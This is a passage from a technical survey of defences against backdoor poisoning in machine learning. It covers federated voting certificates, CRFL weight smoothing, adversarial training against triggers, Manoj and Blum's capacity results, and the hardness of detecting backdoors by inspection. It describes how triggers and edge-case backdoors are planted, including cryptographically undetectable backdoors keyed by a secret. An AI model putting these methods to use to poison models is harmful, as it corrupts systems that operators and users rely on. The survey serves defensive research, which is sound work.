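In federated learning, a certificate against nine changed images isn't much use, since one client can poison all of its data. Federated versions therefore certify against a number of dishonest clients. In the deterministic version of *FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), the server uses each client's ID to assign it to one group, and each group trains its own model by federated averaging or any other method. Each dishonest client can corrupt at most one group, so the same calculation applies.

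With 1,000 clients in 500 groups, 100 of them dishonest, the certified accuracy on MNIST was 81% when all clients had similar data and 74% in a test with less similar data. Most clients would do no more work than in ordinary federated learning, because each helps to train only one model and small groups need fewer rounds. But the server must store all 500 models and run them for every prediction. Secure aggregation is also nearly pointless with groups of about two clients, since the server would learn the sum of only two updates.

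Cao, Jia and Gong (2021), in *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients*, had earlier drawn the groups at random, so that a client could belong to several. The guarantee then depends on the share of groups with at least one dishonest member. On a task with 30 clients, recognising people's activities from their phones' sensors, they used groups of two and could still certify some predictions with eight dishonest clients. Eight is the most possible with groups of that size, because eight clients appear in 47% of all pairs, while nine appear in 52% and could outvote the rest.

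Voting shows more clearly than the trusted-data case that training can resist poisoning while the model stays open to adversarial examples. Suppose all 50 models label a picture x correctly but label a slightly changed version, x + v, wrongly. Both votes are 50 to 0, so corrupting fewer than 25 groups can't change either result. Training is about as resistant to poisoning as this method allows, yet x + v is still an adversarial example, and its certificate guarantees that the wrong label will stay in place. The proof allows this because it holds for any method of training the individual models.

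The distance in Wang and colleagues' theorem hardly matters here either, because an attacker can move the models of 14 groups any distance without changing the outcome of a 40-to-10 vote.

The two kinds of robustness are connected again when an attacker can also change the input. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that voting protects against triggers on the assumption that the triggers don't already fool models trained without poisoned data.

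### Smoothing the weights

*CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) combines noise with voting but trains only one model. In each round, the server averages the updates, scales down the model's weights if their overall norm exceeds a bound ρ, and adds Gaussian noise to every weight. (Norm clipping, as Sun and colleagues use it, scales down the individual updates instead.) After training, the server makes 1,000 noisy copies of the final model and takes a vote among their predictions. If the backdoored model is close enough to the one that training without the attack would have produced, the noisy copies of the two are so similar that the same label wins both votes.

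The certificate holds only if the change attackers make to each poisoned training example, such as adding a trigger, is small enough. The permitted size grows with the training noise and with the winning label's lead. It shrinks if there are more attackers, or if they poison more of their data or multiply their updates by a larger number.

In theory, the permitted size also grows with each honest round after the attack. Every such round multiplies a bound on the difference between the two models by

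2Φ(ρ/σ) − 1

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below z. At ρ/σ = 2 the factor is 0.954, and 100 rounds would reduce the bound by more than 99%. But then the noise on each single weight would be half as large as the permitted length of the entire list, which no useful model could survive. In the default settings that Cao and colleagues used for comparison, ρ is 15 and σ is 0.01. The ratio is 1,500, and the factor is so close to 1 that a computer can't tell the difference. In CRFL's own experiments, longer training didn't increase the largest change that the method could certify.

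The proof also assumes that all the attackers strike in the same round and behave honestly afterwards, although the paper sketches an extension to regular attacks. It requires a convex loss, meaning that any local minimum is also the best overall, which rules out ordinary neural networks. The experiments used logistic regression, a single-layer model, on loan data and handwritten characters. With more training noise, the guarantee covered larger changes, but accuracy fell.

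Cao and colleagues object that a single dishonest client can change its data without limit, and they put the method's certified accuracy at zero with even one such client. The method is not claimed to withstand changes that large, but they are the realistic threat in federated learning. CRFL suggests treating an edge-case backdoor as a change to a whole example. That change would be far larger than a small trigger, so robustness to it would be much harder to certify.

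Fang and Chen (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning*, tested the method on image networks, outside the proof's conditions. Enough noise stopped their attack in most rounds, but the model lost nearly half of its main-task accuracy. They didn't test the voting defence because training hundreds of models would have taken too much computation.

### Large deployments and rare inputs

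These guarantees count attackers in absolute numbers, which is a problem for large deployments. In Sun and colleagues' example of ten million phones, an attacker with 0.1% of them controls 10,000. If the phones are split into 500 groups, each group could contain 20 dishonest phones, and the vote would guarantee nothing. Withstanding 10,000 corrupted groups would take more than 20,000 groups, each with its own model and about 500 phones. Differential privacy would need ε = 0.0001 to limit the same attackers' influence to a factor of e. The guarantees are more realistic for a few dozen hospitals or banks, where one or two dishonest participants may be the main concern.

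Every certificate for a prediction depends on how clearly the top label wins, so certificates may be weaker for rare inputs. The certified accuracies above come mostly from ordinary test images, on which honestly trained models tend to agree. Honest clients in Wang and colleagues' main experiment had no pictures of Southwest Airlines planes, so separately trained models might well disagree about them. If the models voted 27 to 23 instead of 40 to 10, two corrupted groups would be enough to force a tie.

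A certificate also guarantees only the label that honest training would have given, which may already be wrong on a rare input. An operator could check the vote on any rare input it has, but doesn't know which ones the attacker has chosen.

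## Does adversarial training protect against backdoors?

Adversarial training stops some trigger backdoors and makes others easier to plant. The effect depends largely on whether the input changes used in training resemble the trigger and whether the attacker's examples have false labels. There is little reason to expect adversarial training to stop edge-case backdoors, which don't change the input.

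### Attacks that need no poisoned data

Suppose an attacker can use any input change smaller than r as a trigger, and can choose it after training. If the finished model gives the attacker's label to an adversarial example x + v, the attacker doesn't need to poison any training data, because adding v to x works as well as a planted trigger. A defence that stops every such attack must also stop the attack with zero poisoned examples, so it must make the model adversarially robust. For this broad class of attacks, Wang and colleagues' conclusion is true by definition, so proving it doesn't require a theorem about weights.

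Planting a backdoor is usually a narrower task than finding adversarial examples, because the attacker fixes the trigger before training and the same trigger has to work on most inputs. A model can resist every such trigger and still be vulnerable to a different adversarial perturbation on each input.

The reverse implication is more useful to a defender. If a finished model gives the right answer on x under every change in some set, then no trigger in that set works on x, whatever happened during training. If this holds for a share R of inputs, any trigger in the set can succeed on at most a share 1 − R of them. If R is 90%, the limit is 10%.

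Some fixed triggers work even when nobody has tampered with training. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) call these natural backdoors. They searched 56 normally trained models from the internet and found 315, at least one in every model. In one ImageNet classifier, a patch of about 22 × 22 pixels, or 0.9% of the picture, produced the attacker's label on 93.8% of the 50,000 validation images. In a model that classifies film reviews, adding the word "tomatoes" flipped the label on 90% of the test reviews.

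Tao and colleagues trace natural backdoors mainly to the make-up of the training data. Certified defences against poisoning can't remove these backdoors, because training on unpoisoned data produces them.

### How much room a model has for a backdoor

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, worked out when poisoned data can plant a trigger backdoor. They describe the trigger as a patch function, which changes an input without changing its true label. For example, a spam email is still spam after someone adds a hidden character to it.

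In this setting, inputs have one of two labels, and the learner chooses from a fixed set of classifiers, at least one of which is always right. The attacker takes random inputs with one label, applies the patch, gives them the other label and adds them to the training set. The learner then picks a classifier with the fewest errors on the combined data. The attack succeeds if some classifier in the set fits all the data without error and the learner's choice mislabels nearly all patched inputs.

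The result depends on memorization capacity, which is the number of separate sets of irrelevant inputs that the classifiers can label in any way while still labelling ordinary inputs correctly with probability 1.

A linear classifier in two dimensions shows how spare capacity arises. Suppose every ordinary input has the form (x₁, 0), with x₁ between −1 and 1, and the true label is the sign of x₁. The classifier computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and outputs the sign. The second weight has no effect on ordinary inputs, so the attacker can set it to any value. Suppose the trigger adds 1 to the second coordinate. With weights (1, 2), the ordinary input (−0.5, 0) gives −0.5, which is correctly negative, but the patched input (−0.5, 1) gives 1.5. The backdoor works on every negative input without reducing accuracy on ordinary inputs.

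If the data fill only s of d dimensions, the capacity is at least d − s. When d is large enough compared with s, a random direction will work as a trigger, so the attacker doesn't need to know what the data look like.

This example also shows that a training procedure can be open to a backdoor even when the clean model has no adversarial examples in the direction that the backdoor uses. A learner with clean data could choose the weights (1, 0), and then changing the second coordinate would not alter any label.

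In one safe case, points are spread evenly over a disc, and a straight line through the centre divides the two classes. The available classifiers are all the lines through the centre. Turning the line by even one degree mislabels two wedges, which together hold about 0.6% of ordinary inputs. Only the true classifier is right on all ordinary data, so the capacity is zero. Manoj and Blum prove the same for more general convex shapes, provided that the data cover every part of them.

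They then prove that a backdoor is possible exactly when the capacity, counted over sets of patched inputs, is above zero. In that case, some classifier is right on ordinary inputs and gives the attacker's label to every input with a certain patch. That classifier makes no errors on the combined training set, so the learner will pick it or another that makes none. By a standard result in learning theory, a classifier that fits a large enough random sample of patched inputs will also give the attacker's label to nearly all other patched inputs. The number of poisoned examples needed doesn't depend on the amount of clean data, so the poisoned share of a large dataset can be tiny.

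If the capacity is zero, any classifier that gives all patched inputs the attacker's chosen label must also mislabel some share of ordinary inputs. A large clean dataset will contain a few of the inputs it mislabels, so no classifier can fit both the clean and the poisoned training data perfectly, and the attack fails by Manoj and Blum's definition.

That definition of failure is so strict that an attack would count as failing if it lowered main-task accuracy by 0.6%, a loss few operators would notice. Large neural networks probably have plenty of spare capacity in any case, which fits Wang and colleagues' finding that smaller networks were harder to backdoor.

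### Training that contradicts the attacker

Adversarial training can expose this kind of poisoning because it requires labels that conflict with the attacker's. In the two-dimensional example, a clean input (−0.5, 0) has the label "negative". Training against the trigger requires the classifier to label (−0.5, 1) negative as well, but the attacker's poisoned example labels that point positive. No classifier can fit both labels, so some error remains however long training goes on.

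Manoj and Blum show that, with enough data, if adversarial training reaches a low worst-case error, the classifier is robust to every patch in a given set, and otherwise the learner can reject the data as corrupted. This guarantee assumes that the learner knows the set, that some classifier is robust to every patch in it, and that the learner can find the classifier with the lowest worst-case error. Manoj and Blum acknowledge that finding this classifier may take too much computation.

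Manoj and Blum also show that filtering out poisoned data and learning a robust classifier are nearly the same problem. Suppose at most a third of the data is poisoned, and a filter keeps almost all the clean examples and leaves a dataset on which a low worst-case error is possible. Adversarial training on that dataset then gives a classifier that is robust on new inputs. Conversely, a method that learns robustly when a share of up to 2α of the data is poisoned can be used to build a filter for data with a poisoned share of α, for α up to one sixth. They attribute the factor of 2 to their method of proof. The equivalence concerns the amount of data needed. It extends to computing time only where adversarial training is efficient, as it is for some linear classifiers.

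A federated server has no examples to filter, so the result applies better to a company that trains on data collected from the web.

Manoj and Blum tried the method on MNIST digits with a small neural network. The trigger was a faint "X" in the top left corner, which changed no pixel by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. At each step, adversarial training searched for the change within the same limit that most increased the error, then trained the network on the result. The table gives the results when the attacker's label was 0.

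| Poisoned share of data | Backdoor success, ordinary training | Backdoor success, adversarial training | Training error, adversarial training | Worst-case training error, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 9% |
| 5% | 100% | 0% | 7% | 13% |
| 15% | 100% | 1% | 17% | 24% |
| 20% | 100% | 0% | 22% | 27% |
| 30% | 100% | 5% | 33% | 41% |

When 5% of the training data was poisoned, the backdoor always worked after ordinary training and never after adversarial training. Adversarial training evidently kept the network from learning the attacker's labels, since its training errors exceeded the clean model's 2% by almost exactly the share of data that was poisoned. Its error on clean test images stayed at 3% with up to 20% of the data poisoned, and reached 6% with 30% poisoned.

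The worst-case error was less useful for detecting poisoning. At 5% poisoning it rose only from 9% to 13%, and the researchers estimated it from a sample, so each figure could be off by about two points. An operator who had never trained on a clean version of the data wouldn't know that 13% was high.

### When the attacker's labels are correct

Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, found the opposite, that adversarial training made their backdoor much more successful. They used the same digits, limit of 0.3 and poisoned share of 5%.

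Their attacker left the labels unchanged and put a small sticker in the bottom right corner of images from the target class, hoping the model would learn to associate the sticker with that class. The sticker measured 3 × 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 21 × 21 on ImageNet. Poisoning 5% of a dataset with ten equal classes means putting the sticker on half of the target class's images, which is a lot for a real attacker to manage.

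| Dataset | Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under adversarial attack | Backdoor success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 17.2% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 98.8% | 93.4% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.0% | 0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 79.3% | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 72.4% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 55.5% | 18.4% | 65.4% |

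Adversarial training also raised the backdoor success rate when the attacker poisoned less data or used a smaller trigger. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the rate rose from 15.2% to 88.9%. With a single-pixel sticker, it rose from 31.1% to 69.8%. A training method with certified adversarial robustness had the same effect on MNIST, raising the rate from 36.3% to 92.4%.

Weng and colleagues attribute this to the features that each kind of model uses. An ordinary model recognises a class partly from faint patterns that people can't see. These already predict the label well, so the sticker adds little. Adversarial training makes the faint patterns unreliable, so the model has to use features that survive small changes, and the sticker is an excellent one. As evidence, they show maps of the pixels that most affect a prediction, in which the robust model relies more on shapes that a person would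 recognise.

One of their results fits this explanation poorly. They describe another trigger, which removed the blue from a small region, as a non-robust feature, yet adversarial training raised its success rate on CIFAR-10 from 33.5% to 72.4%.

The reviewers accepted that the effect was worth reporting but questioned whether it showed a general trade-off. According to the NeurIPS 2020 meta-review, the paper instead shows that robust models rely on different features and therefore more readily learn triggers that agree with the class label. This seems right, because the experiments measure how readily a model learns one kind of correctly labelled trigger, which is much narrower than robustness to backdoors in general.

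Correct labels also remove the contradiction that helped Manoj and Blum. A 7 with a sticker, labeled "7", is consistent with what adversarial training requires. The model could learn that the sticker is irrelevant only by seeing it on other digits, and training changes of 0.3 per pixel are too small to draw a bold sticker on them. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) supports this distinction between correct and false labels by proving that adversarial training weakens false-label poisoning in kernel models, a simpler family of predictors.

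Filtering out poisoned images also fails on adversarially trained models. Weng and colleagues tested a standard filter that looks for unusual internal activations among images of the target class. When they poisoned 5%, 1% and 0.5% of the CIFAR-10 training images, poisoned images made up 50%, 10% and 5% of the target class, and 50.1%, 10.6% and 5.2% of the images the filter removed. The filter therefore did hardly better than picking images from that class at random.

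### Must the trigger fall within the changes trained against?

The two MNIST experiments differed in both labels and triggers, so they can't show which difference mattered more. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) varied the type and size of the changes used in training. They trained some models against changes to pixel values, with a limit on how much any value could change, and others against spatial changes, which shift pixels slightly, bending the picture. The table gives some of their CIFAR-10 results for a 3 × 3 pixel checkerboard patch and for a cartoon blended faintly over the whole image.

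| Trigger | Changes used in training | Accuracy | Backdoor success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | None | 94.8% | 100% |
| Patch | Pixel values, up to 12/255 | About 80% | 100% |
| Patch | Pixel values, up to 16/255 | About 70% | Close to 0% |
| Patch | Spatial | 84.2% | 3.0% |
| Blended cartoon | None | 94.5% | 98.5% |
| Blended cartoon | Pixel values, up to 4/255 | 87.2% | 4.6% |

Spatial training did much less against the blended cartoon, which still succeeded about 80% of the time. Random spatial changes were a poor substitute for worst-case ones. At about the same accuracy as spatial training, they left the patch with a success rate of 45%.

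These results explain much of the disagreement. Weng and colleagues trained against pixel changes of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, which is in the range where Gao and colleagues also found that adversarial training strengthened a patch backdoor. Gao and colleagues' poisoned images had correct labels in this experiment, so correct labels alone don't make adversarial training useless. But Gao and colleagues poisoned only 0.5% of the images, a tenth of the main rate Weng and colleagues used, and the improvement at 16/255 might not hold with heavier poisoning.

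For a model that really is robust, the 1 − R limit above guarantees protection against triggers that lie within the changes it was trained against, which include Manoj and Blum's faint "X" but not a bold sticker. In practice, adversarial training can also stop triggers outside those changes. Bending an image slightly can't add a checkerboard to it, yet spatial training stopped the checkerboard trigger. Blending even 5% of a cartoon into a picture can change a pixel by almost 13/255, yet training against changes of up to 4/255 stopped the blended trigger. Gao and colleagues conjecture that spatial changes work by distorting the patch during training, so that the model never learns it properly. If so, the training changes need only damage the trigger, which is easier than reproducing it.

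The guarantee also depends on how much robustness the training achieves. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) describes a backdoor whose trigger is a type of adversarial change. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training greatly improved accuracy under adversarial attack but didn't lower this backdoor's success rate. If a trigger fools the model on more images than a standard attack does, either the trigger is outside the range of changes the model was trained to resist, or the standard attack failed to find it. A good robustness score is therefore only weak evidence that a model resists a particular trigger.

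Tao and colleagues found similar gaps when they searched adversarially trained ImageNet models for natural backdoors. Models trained against small changes still had patches that worked more than 70% of the time. Under the strongest training, the search needed a patch larger than the researchers' size limit, but the model's accuracy was 56.1%, compared with 75.8% for an ordinary model. Triggers that altered the style of the whole picture, as a photo filter does, worked 20% of the time under fairly mild adversarial training but 60% of the time under a stronger version.

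### How robust are the best models?

Adversarial robustness remains unsolved even on small images. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests models with a fixed set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 models in its main CIFAR-10 category, where the attacker can change each pixel value by up to 8/255, or about 3% of the full range. *Auto-ART* (2026) includes a model from a March 2026 snapshot of the leaderboard that labels 88.7% of images correctly when they are unchanged and 66.1% under attack. According to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), a larger network by Bartoldson and colleagues ranks first. Its accuracy under attack is about 74%.

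The leading model therefore fails on roughly one image in four, and an attack not on the leaderboard might succeed more often. At R = 74%, the guarantee allows a trigger within 8/255 to succeed on up to 26% of images. For Weng and colleagues' robust ImageNet model, which has 18.4% accuracy under attack, the limit would be 81.6%, so the guarantee would offer little protection.

Adversarial training can still stop known triggers far more often than these limits suggest. Gao and colleagues combined spatial changes with small pixel changes to cover both patches and patterns spread over the whole image. This cut the average success rate of seven trigger attacks on CIFAR-10 from 97.2% to 2.4%, though accuracy fell from 94.4% to 81.6%. On CIFAR-100, the average success rate fell from 97.9% to 5.5% and accuracy from 75.9% to 56.2%. After this training, the most effective trigger on CIFAR-100, a random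 pattern blended into the image, still worked 22.9% of the time.

They also compared this with clipping and noise applied to individual examples in centralized training. With that method, backdoors on CIFAR-10 still succeeded 75.5% of the time on average, and accuracy fell to 70.7%. It was clearly the worse choice against these attacks, although the comparison doesn't directly test clipping each client's whole update.

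Gao and colleagues also designed an attack for someone who knows about the adversarial training. It succeeded less than 3% of the time against a model adversarially trained with perturbations of up to 8/255. But it succeeded at most 48.7% of the time against an ordinary model, where several simpler triggers reached 100%, so its failure is weak evidence of what a more capable attacker could do.

### Adversarial training as a repair

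Backdoors may be easier to remove from adversarially trained models. Weng and colleagues tested a repair method that reconstructs likely triggers from the finished model, then retrains the model on images that carry them, so that it stops associating them with one class. For a complex watermark trigger on CIFAR-10, the repair reduced the backdoor success rate from 99.7% to 39.3% in an ordinary model, and from 92.7% to 1.2% in an adversarially trained one. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training, because the ordinary model had learned from false labels and the adversarially trained one from correct labels. Weng and colleagues suggest combining adversarial training with the repair as a quick way to make a model robust to both adversarial examples and backdoors.

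*Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* uses adversarial examples to repair a backdoored model. In a clean CIFAR-10 model, adversarial examples with no chosen target were spread almost evenly across the classes. A backdoored model assigned more than 40% of them to the attacker's target class, and they produced internal activations similar to those of images with the trigger. A defender can therefore generate adversarial examples from the backdoored model, label them correctly and train the model on them. This works rather like training on correctly labelled images with the trigger, but the defender doesn't need to have seen the trigger.

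The method starts from a small extra dataset, which can include poisoned images because the procedure filters them out as it runs. As the backdoor fades, the same steps become ordinary adversarial training. The paper's claim that adversarial training on poisoned data can't defend against backdoors is too broad, given the results of Manoj and Blum and of Gao and colleagues.

### Adversarial training with dishonest clients

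In federated adversarial training, each client makes worst-case changes to its own data and trains on the results. *Adversarial Robustness Unhardening via Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Kim, Li and colleagues, 2023) found that on CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under attack from 0.6% to 42.7% but lowered ordinary accuracy from 85.3% to 80.5%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under attack rose only from 0.7% to 10.6%.

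A few dishonest clients can undo this improvement while ordinary accuracy stays high, so an operator who checks only that wouldn't notice. Kim and colleagues found that taking the median of the clients' values for each weight resisted the attack fairly well, but they objected that it compromises clients' privacy. So in federated learning, adversarial robustness depends on protection against dishonest clients. Wang and colleagues stressed the reverse, that protection against dishonest clients depends on adversarial robustness.

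The extra computation is also a problem for phones. Weng and colleagues used five search steps per image on CIFAR-10, which makes training take about six times as much computation. Some clients may be unable to do this, which would make honest updates more varied. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, concentrating the adversarial examples on 15 of the 40 clients reduced the model's robustness by 14% with the trimmed mean and by 20% with the median.

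None of these experiments tested an edge-case backdoor, but adversarial training seems unlikely to protect against one. Suppose a dishonest client holds a photograph of a Southwest Airlines plane labelled "truck". Adversarial training on that client trains the model to answer "truck" for the photograph and for every slightly altered version of it. Only a correctly labelled picture within the same small distance of the photograph would directly contradict this, and honest clients are unlikely to have one. The training could even make the backdoor more reliable, because the model would learn to keep the wrong label when the picture varies slightly.

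## Can a server detect a backdoor by inspecting the model?

A server that could find and remove backdoors in the model would not need to keep them out during training. Secure aggregation hides the clients' updates, but the server can still inspect the combined model. Wang and colleagues gave two propositions to show that inspection is hard. The first is correct, but it concerns exact agreement with a reference function, which is not quite what a server needs to check. The proof of the second has an easily fixed error. Cryptography provides stronger evidence, but that evidence assumes an attacker with more control over training than a federated client has.

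Inspection would also have to be quick, because clients receive a new model every round and Bagdasaryan and colleagues considered a backdoor dangerous even if it worked for only one round.

### Checking a network against a reference function

Wang and colleagues generously assume that the server has the trained ReLU network f and a function g that returns the right output for any input, where an input is a list of n numbers between 0 and 1. The server must decide whether f and g agree on every input, and any disagreement counts as a backdoor. Proposition 1 states that this problem is NP-hard. An algorithm that solved it in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size, would prove that P equals NP, which most researchers doubt.

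The proof turns a logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle has n variables, each true or false, and m clauses, each listing three variables or their negations. The question is whether some assignment makes at least one item in every clause true. For each variable, the network takes one input x and computes two numbers:

ReLU(2x − 1) and ReLU(1 − 2x)

At x = 1 (true) these are 1 and 0, and at x = 0 (false) they are 0 and 1. For each clause, the network adds the three numbers that match its items and caps the sum at 1. With c₁ to cₘ as the capped sums, the output is

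f(x) = ReLU(c₁ + … + cₘ − (m − 1))

When every input is 0 or 1, the output is 1 if all the clauses hold and 0 if any fails. For example, if the two clauses are "a or b or c" and "not a or not b or c", the input (1, 0, 0) satisfies both, so the output is 2 − 1 = 1. The input (1, 1, 0) satisfies only the first, so the output is 1 − 1 = 0.

The reference function g is 0 everywhere, so each satisfying assignment is a "backdoor". Inputs between 0 and 1 add no false alarms. If f is positive at such a point, the server can round each coordinate to 0 or 1, with 0.5 rounding up. Rounding never lowers a clause's sum, so f stays positive and the rounded point satisfies the formula. A fast backdoor checker could therefore be used to solve 3-SAT quickly.

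This is a worst-case result, so a checker could fail on networks built to encode hard computational problems and still work on every network that people train in practice.

The proposition's test is also stricter than the one a server needs, because even a model trained without an attacker makes mistakes. Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model started at 77.7% accuracy, so it would have failed the test before any attack. A server needs to tell planted errors from ordinary ones, and even a search for triggers can't do this reliably, since normally trained models have natural backdoors too. In another respect the server's task is harder than the proposition assumes, because the server doesn't have the true function g. If it did, it could use g instead of training a model.

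### What the 2026 refutation changes

NP-hardness does not exclude algorithms that are slower than polynomial but faster than exponential. Until October 2026, researchers could rule these out by appealing to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that for some c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs time 2^(cn). The network in the reduction has one input per variable, so under that hypothesis a general checker would have needed time exponential in the number of inputs.

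The hypothesis is false. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the theorist Lance Fortnow, describes an OpenAI algorithm that solves 3-SAT with n variables and m clauses in time

(n + m)^O(1) · 2^O(n log log n / √(log n))

For large n, the second exponent falls below cn for every c > 0. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a second algorithm that also refutes the hypothesis. An internal Claude model found its core without human input. Both results have computer-checked proofs.

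The hypothesis therefore no longer supports a claim that detection needs exponential time. Wang and colleagues wrote about polynomial time instead, and P versus NP was still open when Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) appeared in November.

The refutation also doesn't give servers a way to detect backdoors. The reduction turns 3-SAT into checking networks, not the reverse, so a faster 3-SAT algorithm removes one reason to think that checking is slow but doesn't provide a way to check. OpenAI's algorithm wouldn't help in practice anyway. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is far more than any computer could store.

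### An error in the second proposition

Proposition 2 concerns searches that follow gradients, changing an input step by step in whatever direction most affects the output. Wang and colleagues construct two networks with one neuron each. Writing x̄ for the average of the n coordinates,

f(x) = max(x̄ − 1, 0) and g(x) = max(x̄ − 1/2, 0)

The average can't exceed 1, so f is 0 everywhere. When every coordinate is 1, g is 1/2, so the networks disagree there. Wherever the average is below 1/2, both networks output 0 and have zero gradient, so the gradient can't guide a search toward an input where they disagree.

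Wang and colleagues assume that inputs are uniformly distributed and state that the region where the average is at least 1/2 has probability at most e^(−n/2). Its probability is actually one half, because replacing every coordinate x by 1 − x turns an average above 1/2 into an equally likely one below it. A server that compared the networks on ten random inputs would miss the difference less than 0.1% of the time.

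The proof cites Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that the average exceeds 1/2 by at least t:

P(x̄ ≥ 1/2 + t) ≤ e^(−2nt²)

The construction has t = 0, which gives a bound of 1. A bound of e^(−n/2) would require t = 1/2, but then g would be 0 everywhere and there would be no backdoor. Moving the threshold to 3/4 repairs the proof. The bound becomes e^(−n/8), or about 3 in 10⁴³ for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, and the networks still differ by 1/4 when every coordinate is 1.

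The conference version of the proposition describes the region as ["vanishingly small"](S6) instead of exponentially small.

 

Wang and colleagues' new wording fits the repaired construction, but with a threshold of 1/2 the region is neither.

Even the repaired proposition is narrow, because it covers only searches that use outputs and gradients, while a server also has its model's weights. In this example, the server could see immediately from the weights that it should try raising every coordinate to 1. One reviewer of Wang and colleagues' paper asked how strong the assumption of uniform data was, and another asked whether the edge-case sets in the experiments really had "exponentially small measure". The sets almost certainly did not. Uniformly random pixels look like static, not photographs, and an input with a probability of 3 in 10⁴³ would be useless to an attacker because nobody would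 ever encounter it.

A backdoor that affects only rare inputs is also hard to detect by testing. If it affects one in 100,000 ordinary inputs, a test set of 300,000 would contain about three of them. A model that is 90% accurate would make about 30,000 errors on that set, so three more would not stand out.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* gives a stronger reason for pessimism. It considers a customer who pays an untrusted company to train a classifier. The company keeps a secret key that lets it flip the classifier's label for any input by changing the input slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no polynomial-time test can distinguish the classifier from an honestly trained one.

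The first construction works for any classifier, provided that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and digital signatures depend on them. Without the key, no efficient method can find an input on which the backdoored classifier's output differs from the original's. Someone who reads the weights might notice that the network contains something extra, but still couldn't find an input that triggers the backdoor.

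The second construction hides the backdoor even from a tester who has all the weights and the training data. The company runs the prescribed training program on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The proof covers certain networks with one hidden layer, whose first-layer weights stay at their random starting values. It assumes that some problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard, an assumption that also underlies post-quantum cryptography. Both constructions require only that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve the underlying problems, so a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis would not by itself undermine them.

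Suppose a training method always produces a classifier with no adversarial examples. If someone can plant an undetectable backdoor in its output, there is a second classifier that no efficient test can distinguish from the first, but that has an adversarial example near every input. An efficient test that certifies the first as robust will almost always wrongly certify the second too, so such a test can avoid errors only by certifying neither. Inspecting a finished classifier from an untrusted trainer therefore can't be enough in general to establish that it is robust, however good training methods become.

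A federated client has much less power than this company. The server chooses the network's structure and its initial random weights, and it averages the client's update with many others. The paper shows that anyone can rewrite a network, with one extra layer, so that further gradient descent never changes it. But a client can't add a layer to the shared model. If it could, honest clients' updates would all be zero, which the server would notice even under secure aggregation. Nobody has shown that a client sending clipped updates can plant a backdoor with these guarantees. The constructions also rely on changing the input, so they don't cover edge-case backdoors.

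### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A server may be able to disable a backdoor that it can't detect. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors* analyses a method that, like PixelDP, averages the model's outputs over noisy copies of each input. Suppose the model gives +1 for an input and −1 once the attacker adds a trigger. If the noise spoils the trigger in 97 of 100 copies, the average is 0.94 and the label stays +1. Averaging guarantees that nearby inputs have similar outputs, no matter how maliciously someone trained the model.

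The server has to know roughly how large the trigger can be. More noise covers larger triggers but makes the model less accurate, and an attacker who knows the amount of noise can design a trigger to withstand it. Within its range, the method removes all adversarial examples along with the triggers, so for small triggers it supports Wang and colleagues' view that protection from backdoors and adversarial robustness go together. The method does little against an edge-case backdoor, because the model will probably also label noisy copies of a Southwest plane "truck".

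The server can also train the model further on clean data, which removed a trigger backdoor in Fenaux and colleagues' experiment. But this would fail on the network that gradient descent can't change.

The server could instead require a cryptographic proof that each client ran the training program correctly, including its random choices. Producing such proofs takes considerably more work than the training. The proofs would rule out model poisoning, but a client could still run the correct program on false data.

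### Defence when a task is learnable

Theory shows that detection is sometimes possible when the defender examines a suspicious input together with the model. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) summarises a result by Christiano and colleagues from the same year. An attacker plants a backdoor that works on an input drawn at random from the data, and a defender tries to detect it. With unlimited computation, the defender can succeed exactly when the class of possible functions is learnable from examples. A class is learnable when its VC dimension is finite. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the functions can label in every possible way, which is 3 for straight lines in a plane.

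Roughly, the defender can label fresh random inputs with the suspect model, train a second model on them, and compare the two models' outputs on the suspicious input. The backdoor affects so few ordinary inputs that the second model is unlikely to learn it. But Christiano and colleagues show, under cryptographic assumptions, that a defender with limited computation cannot defend some classes of models, including the class of all polynomial-size circuits.

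Choosing the input at random matters a lot here. A second model trained on ordinary inputs will usually be right about another ordinary input, but the two models might disagree on edge cases even without a backdoor. Large neural networks also have such rich function classes that we can learn little about them from the standard learning guarantees.

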